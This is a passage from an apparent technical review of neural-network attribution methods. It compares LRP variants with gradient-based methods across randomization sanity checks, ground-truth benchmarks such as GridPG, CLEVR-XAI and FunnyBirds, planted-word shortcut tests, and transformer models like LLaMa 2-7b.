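The proof by Nie and colleagues starts with a randomly weighted network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. For any patch of the image, a filter activates its ReLU only if it points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. Adding many such filters with positive weights cancels the parts that point elsewhere, so the sum resembles the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back, so it adds up the active filters with positive weights only. It therefore rebuilds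 each patch, and so the whole image, whichever class the user asks about. The ordinary gradient gives the same filters both positive and negative weights, so they cancel and leave noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand 3 × 3 × 3 filters are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1.

Training changes the result somewhat, because the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 filter out patches that don't activate them, removing much of the background and leaving the object's outlines. But randomizing the fully connected layers, which decide between classes, made almost no difference. On 10,000 photographs, switching to another class changed the gradient heatmaps far more than those of Guided Backpropagation. When a tiny perturbation made the network misclassify a panda, the gradient heatmap changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation heatmap hardly changed.

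A method can therefore do well on the occlusion test even if its heatmaps reveal almost nothing about which class the network chose, or why. This can happen because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and the parts of the image that activate the convolutional layers are mostly on that object. Occluding those parts lowers the score of the correct class whether or not the heatmap was specific to that class.

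The blurred filling probably helped as well. Blurring destroys the texture of fur or feathers but barely changes a plain patch of sky, so methods that highlight edges and texture will pick the patches that the test damages most. One control would be to run an edge detector's output through the same occlusion test. If it also beat Integrated Gradients, LRP's win would be weak evidence of its faithfulness. Binder and colleagues did not report this comparison.

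The rest of the reply also does not explain the most damaging result, which is that z+ produces the same heatmap for a cat and a dog in a fully trained network. Noise can explain why gradient methods score well when weights change, and preserved activations can explain why LRP heatmaps change only a little. But the cat and dog comparison involves no random weights, and the two class scores come from different weights in the final layer.

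The reply is a valid objection to a different conclusion, that the plain gradient explains a network better because its heatmap changes more. A change in SSIM doesn't show which method explains the network better.

### Whether the images are to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the problem to the test images. If a photograph contains a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one might both respond mostly to that object. Their heatmaps would then be similar even if the attribution method were perfect. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it influences both the trained network and the test images.

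They built tasks where the correct heatmap should differ from what a random network produces. In one task, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes an extra shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the kind of shape, each with 99% accuracy. In a second task, a ResNet-18 was given pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a fixed list of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown for both tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to the task, while the random networks' heatmaps covered both objects.

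So Guided Backpropagation does depend on training, and the claim that its heatmaps ignore the network is too strong. This fits what Nie and colleagues found, because a network trained to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers. But Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different purposes. They did not test LRP, or whether one network's heatmaps differ between two classes in the same image, which is where z+ fails. The picture of the cat and the dog already had two objects, so a lone centred object can't explain that failure.

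### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages each heatmap over several noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise be mistaken for sensitivity. For the plain gradient, though, the averaged heatmap is SmoothGrad, so the test evaluates a better method than the one being checked.

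Efficient MPRT compares the heatmap's complexity before and after randomization instead of using a similarity score. A heatmap of a random network should be more complex than one of a trained network. This avoids the problem with SSIM, because a heatmap that is already mostly noise can't become much more complex.

However, it may still pass methods that are insensitive to class. Guided Backpropagation reproduces fine background detail when a network is random and drops it when the network is trained. Its heatmap should therefore become more complex after randomization, which would count in its favour even though the heatmap is nearly the same for every class. Both repairs make it safer to conclude that a heatmap depends on the weights, but comparing two classes directly remains the better test of class sensitivity.

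### The alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for the behavior of Guided Backpropagation and z+. Both belong to a family of rules that drop negative terms during the backward pass. They argue that in a random network, this makes the backward signal resemble the activations at each layer, and that the resemblance grows from each layer to the one below. By the time the signal reaches the pixels, it resembles the image. Randomizing the top layers doesn't interrupt this process, so the heatmap stays much the same.

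They tested the account on VGG-16 by applying these rules to more and more layers, starting at the top. The cosine similarity between heatmap and image rose as they did so, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones. This casts doubt on reading such a heatmap as a record of what the network learned. They also correctly predicted from the account that any distribution of weights without a preferred direction would work as well as a Gaussian one, which goes beyond what Nie and colleagues proved.

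Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the reply by Binder and colleagues. They propagated only the largest 10% of activations in a layer, and then only the smallest 10% of those above zero. When propagated from the higher layers, the two heatmaps were almost the same. If strong activations were the main reason heatmaps survive randomization, removing them should have changed the heatmap.

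Their evidence against Sixt and colleagues is weaker. They deleted most of the weights, for example keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, rather than randomizing the upper layers. The heatmaps lost much of their content, which they take to show that z+ can respond to changes at the top. But the theorem doesn't rule this out for convolutional networks, where the layers above can still determine how much relevance each location gets. Deleting nearly all the weights would cut off relevance to most locations. Both explanations can be true, since the convergence accounts for the lost class information and the alignment accounts for why the remaining picture looks like the object.

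Zheng and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps show the input information a network uses and should not serve as scores for individual pixels. That reading is reasonable for z+ if "uses" means "lets through to the upper layers". But accepting it means giving up LRP's original aim of dividing one class's score among the pixels.

### What the results mean for each rule

None of the convergence measurements covers LRP-γ, but some algebra gives an idea of what to expect. If a neuron's positive contributions add up to $P$ and its negative ones to $-N$, LRP-γ splits its relevance exactly as an α–β rule would with

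$$\alpha=\frac{(1+\gamma)P}{(1+\gamma)P-N},\qquad \beta=\alpha-1$$

and LRP-0 is the case γ = 0. Take the two groups of neurons again, with $N=0.8P$ at every neuron, so that most of the positive input cancels:

| Rule | α | Factor per layer | Cat–dog difference after five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 2.0 | 32 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| α2β1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
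| z+ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

In this example, heatmaps for different classes stay distinct when γ is small and become alike when it is larger. The crossover depends on how strongly contributions cancel in a given network, so nobody can read a safe value of γ off the table. Raising γ makes a heatmap steadier but less sensitive to class, so analysts who tune γ for a clean picture will tend to reduce its class sensitivity.

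The experiments support different conclusions for different rules:

| Rule | Outcome | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Passes if the signs count; often looks unchanged to the eye | The scores depend on the weights and the class, but noise may account for much of the change |
| LRP-ε, small ε | Close to LRP-0 on ReLU networks | As for LRP-0 |
| z+ | Fails on all three networks | The heatmap can't explain why the network preferred one class to another |
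| α2β1 | Fails | As for z+, with slower convergence |
| α5β4 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Some class information may survive, at the price of noisier heatmaps |
| LRP-0 on top, α–β below | Partial pass on VGG-16, fails on ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 the class affects which regions light up, but not the detail inside them |
| LRP-γ | Convergence not measured | Depends on γ, the network and the rules in other layers |

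How serious a failure is depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and a scan contains little evidence for a competing diagnosis. A heatmap of the features that reach the upper layers may be good enough there, but it isn't good enough for a photograph with two animals or a scan with signs of two diseases. Anyone planning to use LRP on such data can check their combination of rules in a few minutes by computing the heatmaps for both classes on images that contain both and seeing whether they differ in the right places.

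## Tests in which the right answer is known

For an ordinary network, nobody knows which places a heatmap should highlight, so nobody can check whether the heatmap is right. Researchers have therefore built images, tasks and networks that fix at least part of the answer in advance, some much more firmly than others.

### Object masks on photographs

The weakest design compares a heatmap with hand-drawn outlines of objects in photographs. One measure takes the pixels above a threshold and divides their area of overlap with the object by the total area covered by either. The pointing game only checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

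Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, list problems with both the pointing game and the overlap measure. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scores well in the pointing game. The overlap measure rewards covering the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. Both are also valid only if the network relies on the object, and image classifiers are known to miss a cow on a beach and to find sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful heatmap for the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag would highlight the tag and score zero.

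So these scores measure plausibility unless someone has shown that the network ignores the background, for instance by swapping backgrounds and checking that the output doesn't change. Even then, we can't tell from the mask which part of the object mattered.

### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used a design called the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG. It joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own. The attribution explains the score for one of the four classes. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score at pixel $p$, the result for cell $i$ is

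$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}$$

A perfect attribution gets 1, and one spread evenly over the grid gets 0.25.

An earlier version, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), left out LRP and found that all the backpropagation methods it tested did poorly at the pixel level. The later version added LRP, which put most of its relevance in the right cell on VGG19 and the 152-layer ResNet-152. On the same networks, the positive scores of Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Five other convolutional networks showed the same pattern. LRP used the ε rule with ε = 0.25 in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule for pixels in the first convolutional layer.

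This success depended on the propagation rule. When Rao and colleagues replaced z+ with LRP-γ and varied γ, the pixel-level heatmaps localized poorly for values up to 0.01 and well from 0.1 upward. At the last convolutional layer, LRP-ε, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients all find the right cell. Their explanation is that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the sign of the relevance through the lower layers, so the location found at that layer is kept down to the pixels. A high score then shows that the rule passes on a coarse location, but does not establish whether the rule describes what the lower layers did. This fits the randomization result for a similar mixture of rules on VGG-16, where changing the upper layers altered which regions were highlighted but not the detail inside them.

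Blurring a gradient heatmap can also improve localization when a coarse location is enough. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients blurred with a very wide filter localized better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. In a test on VGG11, blurring also worked better than SmoothGrad's averaging, and it needs no extra passes through the network. Blurring improved Gradient×Input on VGG19 too, but not on the same network with batch normalization. Gradient heatmaps therefore contain much of the location information that GridPG measures, along with noise that partly cancels over a neighbourhood. LRP ought to be compared with blurred Integrated Gradients on this test.

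The answer that GridPG treats as correct can also be wrong, because the network can use cells other than the target cell. In one grid, two cells held dogs of different breeds, and covering the second dog changed the score for the first. GridPG penalizes an attribution that correctly shows this effect.

### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues designed the CLEVR-XAI benchmark so that the network has to pick one object among several. Its images are computer-drawn scenes of 3 to 10 geometric solids on a plain grey surface. Each of its 39,761 simple questions is about one object (for example, what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of), and a correct explanation should highlight that object's pixels. The network, which combines a small convolutional part with a module that compares pairs of image locations, answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

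The benchmark has two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall on the target object, where $K$ is the object's size in pixels.

| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object | Mass on target, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+ in hidden layers, box rule for pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
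| z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

(The box rule is a version of LRP for inputs with a known minimum and maximum.) This is the most complete comparison of LRP with gradient methods against a known answer, and LRP clearly does better. As on the grids, the advantage comes from rules that favour positive contributions, while LRP-ε applied in every layer did very poorly.

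The researchers, one of whom helped to develop LRP, tuned every method on the benchmark itself and reported its best variant. This helped the gradient methods at least as much as LRP. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with its usual baseline of zero, and SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend. Plain z+ in every layer, which has nothing to tune except how to combine the colour channels, still beat the tuned Integrated Gradients. However, mass accuracy was highest when the channels were combined by squaring their values, which favours sharp peaks. If two regions of equal size have scores of 3 and 1, the first holds 75% of the relevance but 90% of the squared relevance. The score of 0.85 is therefore not the share of the output that LRP assigned to the target.

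The table also shows what the methods placed outside the target. Integrated Gradients placed 3% on the background but 26% on other objects, compared with 11% for LRP. Gradient×Input placed 44% on the background. Much of that background share disappears for targets of more than 1,000 pixels, where its score rises from 0.43 to 0.77, probably because faint noise across a whole image outweighs a small object more easily than a large one.

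Relevance on the other objects may not be a mistake. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to tell it apart from everything else in the scene, and it is designed to compare locations in pairs. Arras and colleagues checked their answer key with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the target, and got nearly the same scores (0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients). But a network still has to find an object before it can identify the colour, so the check confirms that the target matters without ruling out that the other objects matter too.

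The CLEVR-XAI results are compatible with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that z+ heatmaps lose information about the class being explained, although Arras and colleagues present them as evidence against it. In CLEVR-XAI the question is an input, so changing it changes the network's activations before the backward pass begins, and z+ depends on those activations. Sixt and colleagues kept the activations fixed and changed only the class being explained. z+ could therefore score 0.80 on CLEVR-XAI and still return the same heatmap for "red" and "blue". Repeating their test on CLEVR-XAI would mean keeping the image and question fixed and generating a heatmap for a wrong answer.

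### Words planted in text

A trained network might solve a synthetic task in a way its designers did not intend. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a cue and then checking the network's behaviour. They added invented words to film reviews and online comments and made the label depend on those words. In the simplest version, the label depends on a single word. In the second, a word counts only if another word is also present, and in the third, the label depends on the order of two words.

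Two checks establish that the network uses the cue. A network trained on the altered data has to get close to 100% on new texts whose label depends only on the planted words, and a network trained on the original data has to do no better than chance on them. Both held, with accuracies of at least 99.7% and of 50%. The score is precision, the share of the planted words among the top-ranked one or two words. Averaged over three datasets and three kinds of cue, the results were:

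| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length of the gradient vector for each word) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, better baseline for each network | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The plain gradient, which image researchers treat as the weakest baseline, came last on the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. On BERT, a transformer, the plain gradient was almost perfect, while Gradient×Input missed more than half of the planted words.

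Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. That would explain why the plain gradient succeeds but not why Gradient×Input fails. Layer normalization may contribute to that failure. BERT rescales each word's vector right after the input, so stretching the vector changes the output relatively little. Gradient×Input measures the effect of this stretching, so it can be small even for a word that decides the answer.

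The study tested neither LRP nor SmoothGrad, but it is relevant because LRP is often compared with Gradient×Input. On a transformer like BERT, outperforming Gradient×Input would be weak evidence for LRP, and the stronger baseline is the length of the gradient vector.

### Birds with removable parts

We know that a planted word is important, but not how important it is compared with the rest of the text. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures importance directly. It uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and can redraw any image with a part missing. Half of the training set had parts removed at random, so the network was also trained on incomplete birds. This avoids the main weakness of removal tests on photographs.

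The result consists of three scores, each from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether the parts marked as important are enough to identify the species and whether removing them changes the answer, with a penalty for marking irrelevant parts. For correctness, the researchers add up the attribution within each part and compute its rank correlation with the fall in the class score when they remove that part, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. For contrastivity, they choose two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird, and check whether the heatmap for each species favours the parts it shares.

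LRP was tested only on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The version used, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines relevance with gradients of the attention weights, so it is a hybrid of propagation-based and gradient methods.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP for transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
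| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The lead over Gradient×Input is large. The lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.04 and may be due to chance, since Integrated Gradients' own mean changed by 0.035 when Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer a second time. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

Correctness is the column closest to faithfulness, and no method did well in it. On the original scale of −1 to 1, the correlations were 0.48 for LRP, 0.30 for Integrated Gradients and 0.02 for Gradient×Input. RISE reached 0.58, but the test somewhat favors it, since both RISE and the answer key work by removing parts of the input. The answer key also simplifies, because removing one part at a time misses cases where either of two parts would have been enough.

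### Patches without effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, object that a synthetic dataset can't guarantee which features a network learns. They instead start with a trained network and construct an input for it. On an image of random noise, they optimize one patch until it triggers class A. They then optimize a second patch to trigger class B without changing the score for A, whether or not the first patch is present. The second patch is a null feature for A, so an attribution for A should assign it no importance.

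This removes the ambiguity we saw in the small network in the first section, where occlusion gave $x_2$ a score of 0 and Shapley values gave it 0.5. Both methods give a score of zero to a patch that makes no difference in any combination.

One score measured how much attribution each method wrongly gave to the null patch, with 0 being ideal. Over 1,000 generated images, the plain gradient scored 0.84, Integrated Gradients 0.53 and Grad-CAM 0.14. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, scored 0.05. The method closest to LRP in the study, DeepSHAP, had the worst score, 1.03. It approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backward with DeepLIFT's rules. In a second test, which compared heatmaps for the two classes, DeepSHAP's heatmap also changed less than that of Integrated Gradients.

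Removing the null patches, which should have no effect, still changed the output by about 7%. A patch can also have no effect as a whole because the effects of its pixels cancel out, in which case nonzero scores for individual pixels are correct. The result is still a reason for caution about LRP, because the z+ rule also gave a third of the credit to a null feature in Network B from the section on mathematical analysis, which is simple enough to check by hand.

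### Networks with cut connections

The right answer is most certain in DiFull, a variant in which Rao and colleagues pass the four photographs of a grid through the convolutional layers separately and connect each class score to the features of only one cell. The other three cells therefore can't influence that score. To make the test harder, they use the same class for the top left and bottom right photographs.

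Grad-CAM failed by highlighting both photographs of the repeated class. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP were all nearly perfect, because the derivative and the relevance through a missing connection are both zero. The test with the most certain right answer therefore doesn't distinguish propagation-based methods from gradient methods. It also doesn't test how a method distributes scores within the correct cell, where random scores would do just as well.

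A small change to the network does separate them. Between the final features and the classifier, Rao and colleagues insert a linear layer that copies the features the classifier uses and adds two extra neurons. One sums the features of the disconnected cells, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the network computes the same function as before. The z+ rule keeps the positive contribution and drops the negative one. If the useful contributions add up to 2 and the positive extra neuron contributes 18, 90% of the relevance goes to cells that have no effect on the output. In the experiment, nearly all of the relevance went to those cells. The added layer doesn't change the Gradient×Input attributions.

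This is network B again, built from the features of a trained image classifier. No one would deliberately train such a network, but the failure requires only large contributions that cancel, and a trained network may well contain some.

### Suppressor variables

Most of these answer keys are based on the assumption that a feature that carries no information about the label should get no attribution. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have drawn attention to suppressor variables, which are features for which this assumption fails.

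Suppose a label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and $d$ is noise that has nothing to do with it. One sensor records both, and a second sensor records only the noise:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best linear model, $f=x_1-x_2$, recovers $y$ exactly. The weight of −1 on $x_2$ cancels the noise in $x_1$, even though $x_2$ on its own is useless for predicting $y$.

For $y=1$, the attributions depend on the noise:

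| Method | $d=0.5$, input (1.5, 0.5) | $d=-0.5$, input (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0 | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Positive contributions only (α1β0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the right-hand column, half of the credit for a correct prediction goes to a sensor that carries no information about the label. Someone who assumes that the scores show which inputs carry information about $y$ will be misled, whether the scores come from LRP or from a gradient. Dropping negative contributions gives $x_2$ the desired score of zero in one case, but only because the noise happened to be positive.

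For a linear model, replacing each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output answers the question about clues. Here the covariance with $f$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Unlike ordinary attribution methods, this calculation needs data as well as the model.

The counterargument is that the model does use $x_2$. If the second sensor fails and reports zero, the output for the first input rises from 1 to 1.5, and over many inputs the predictions get worse. An engineer who wants to know what the model depends on needs a nonzero score for $x_2$, and a method that returned zero would be unfaithful. In that sense the attributions are right, but it is wrong to read them as evidence about the label. A doctor looking for signs of a disease in a scan needs a feature like $x_2$ to score zero, and should not take a high score as a sign that the region is diseased.

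Suppressors also make the known answers less reliable. The grey surface in CLEVR-XAI carries no information about the objects, but it shows how the scene is lit, and the lighting varies. A network could therefore have good reason to use the surface, to correct an object's apparent colour. Some of the relevance that Gradient×Input assigned to the background could be legitimate, though 44% seems far too much for this to explain all of it.

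### A physical system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) takes the right answers from physics, using the Lorenz-63 system. The system's three equations are a simplified model of convection, and their solutions trace a chaotic path around two lobes. A small ReLU network learned to forecast the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, explaining 99.99% of the variance.

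The known equations give the true derivative of the future state with respect to the present one, without using the network. Putting this derivative into each method's formula gives a separate reference for each family: the derivative itself for the plain gradient, the derivative times the state for Gradient×Input and LRP, and an integral along a path for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Apart from the α1β0 rule, the magnitudes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. A benchmark with a single reference would have given some good methods low scores because they compute a different quantity.

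On a small network, LRP-ε and LRP-γ changed the result little from Gradient×Input, with which both correlated at 0.95. α1β0 correlated at 0.68. The reference for LRP is the Gradient×Input formula applied to the true equations, so any rule that departs from Gradient×Input will tend to depart from the reference too. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that α1β0 is less faithful.

Surprisingly, the network's attributions differed most from the physical references in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. An attribution that disagrees with the physics may therefore accurately describe a network that learned the wrong slopes. We can't tell what a network computes from a system's equations or from the rules that generated a dataset.

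### From test networks to large models

LRP's best results in tests with known answers come from convolutional networks. The grids are the most realistic of these tests because they use ordinary ImageNet classifiers with up to 152 layers. The rankings are less likely to hold for other architectures. On the birds, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on VGG16 (0.86 to 0.85) but much lower on ViT-B/16 (0.66 to 0.82). With planted words, the plain gradient ranked last on the LSTM and first on BERT.

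The ranking of methods may change on a harder task, even with the same kind of network. On the LSTM, Gradient×Input found every single-word cue in the IMDB film reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue needed a second word for context. A planted cue is also unusually strong, because it alone decides the label. Large language models often draw on many weak cues spread over a long text, and a method that finds one strong cue may still divide credit badly among weak ones.

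The procedure is easier to apply to other models than the results are to generalize. Anyone who can fine-tune a large model can plant a cue in it, confirm from its behaviour that it relies on the cue, and check which attribution methods identify the cue. However, fine-tuning makes the model slightly different from the one of interest, and the cue establishes the right answer only for the input, not for the internal components that process it. Even so, running LRP through the test by Bastings and colleagues, with the rules chosen beforehand, and comparing it with the length of the gradient vector would require few resources and fill an obvious gap.

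## Removal tests on transformers and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many recent image networks, also multiply and divide activations by one another. The classical LRP rules don't specify how to split relevance at these steps. The ordinary derivative exists there, but it can give an important input a score of zero. Researchers therefore had to modify both LRP and gradient methods before they could compare them fairly on a language model.

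### Attention, normalization and gates

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Image transformers do the same with square patches. Each layer computes an update to these vectors and adds it to them through a skip connection.

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key gives an attention score $u_j$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token with the query receives the weighted average of the values:

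$$s_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}},\qquad o=\sum_j s_j v_j$$

Normalization keeps activations in a steady range by dividing each token's vector by a measure of its size. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean first, while RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, does not.

Gated layers multiply values that come from the same input. GELU and SiLU multiply a neuron's input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that input, and SwiGLU multiplies the outputs of two branches that take the same vector as input.

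### Why Gradient×Input fails at normalization

Take a vector with only two numbers and look at the first one after normalization:

$$y=\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}$$

For the input (3, 4) the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so Gradient×Input gives (0.384, −0.384), which adds up to zero. It would do so for any input. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor $c$ leaves $y$ unchanged, and the sum of the Gradient×Input scores measures exactly that kind of change:

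$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\frac{d}{dc}f(cx)\Big|_{c=1}=0$$

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the same for LayerNorm, apart from the effect of the small constant that implementations add to the denominator for stability. With a variance of 1 and a constant of $10^{-6}$, the scores account for about a millionth of the output.

This matters because normalization works on one token at a time, and a token's score is usually the sum of the scores across its vector. If a word's vector is (3, 4), its two scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 however much the output depends on the word. In a typical language model, a word's effect on other tokens through the first layer therefore adds nothing to its Gradient×Input score. In later layers, the skip connection makes the cancellation incomplete.

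Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline has the same problem. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), $y$ is 0.6 everywhere except right at the start, where it jumps. Summing over 50 evenly spaced points that end at the input misses this jump and gives attributions of about (1.73, −1.73), which again add up to zero.

The usual remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant, in this case 5, during the backward pass. The scores become (0.6, 0).

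| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Frozen denominator | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion (one input set to zero) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

(The last row takes the output to be 0 when both inputs are 0.) Freezing the denominator restores the total but hides a real effect. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1, so $x_2$ should get a negative score, and the frozen version doesn't give it one. The example shows why Gradient×Input can undervalue a whole token, but experiments are needed to tell whether freezing gives a better ranking.

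### Rules for attention, gates and positions

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treated both the normalization denominators and the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and all the relevance goes to the values. A word that affects only the attention weights therefore receives no relevance. Later papers call this method CP-LRP or AliLRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the layers between them, so results reported under these names don't all come from the same method.

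*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) kept the frozen denominators but let relevance flow through the attention weights. It passed relevance through GELU and SiLU unchanged, which amounts to freezing the gate's factor. Only products and the softmax still needed rules.

Gradient×Input counts products twice, which is the opposite of the problem with normalization. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. An input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5 to give 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but Gradient×Input returns 360 because the product rule of calculus adds one term for each factor. The half rule of Achtibat and colleagues gives each factor half of the product's relevance, which brings the total back to 180. They show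 that Shapley values lead to the same split.

The half rule's agreement with Shapley values holds for a single product of two factors, but not when products are chained. Shapley values would give each factor of $abc$ a third of the relevance. If a program computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, the half rule instead gives $c$ half and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. If the program computes $a(bc)$, $a$ gets half, so the result depends on the grouping, which is another failure of implementation invariance.

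For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule

$$R_j=u_j\Big(R'_j-s_j\sum_k R'_k\Big)$$

where $R'_j$ is the relevance that has reached the weight $s_j$. Despite its unfamiliar look, this is Gradient×Input applied to the softmax. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 2 and 0, whose values are 1 and 0. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88. With frozen weights, all 0.88 goes to the first token's value. AttnLRP gives the value 0.44 and the attention scores 0.105, and leaves 0.335 unassigned. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that a softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a bias.

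Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add relevance for position. Attention on its own treats tokens as an unordered set, so models have to mark the order somehow. Some add a position vector $P$ to the token's initial vector $E$. Many recent language models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Earlier LRP variants gave the position no relevance. Where a model adds a position vector, Bakish and colleagues split the relevance $R$ of each number in the combined vector with the LRP-ε rule:

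$$R_P=\frac{P}{P+E+\varepsilon}\,R$$

For rotated queries and keys, they take half of each one's relevance at every layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its ordinary relevance and of its positional relevance from all layers.

### AttnLRP against gradient methods

Achtibat and colleagues ran removal tests on the image transformer ViT-B-16 with ImageNet photographs, and on LLaMa 2-7b with IMDB film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. The score is the area between the two removal curves, as in the symmetric relevance gain.

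| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

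AttnLRP has the best score in every column, and its lead over the standard gradient methods is far larger than LRP's lead on convolutional networks. On Wikipedia, it beats the next-best method, gradient-weighted attention rollout, by 12%. That method is a hybrid that weights attention maps by their gradients and combines them across layers.

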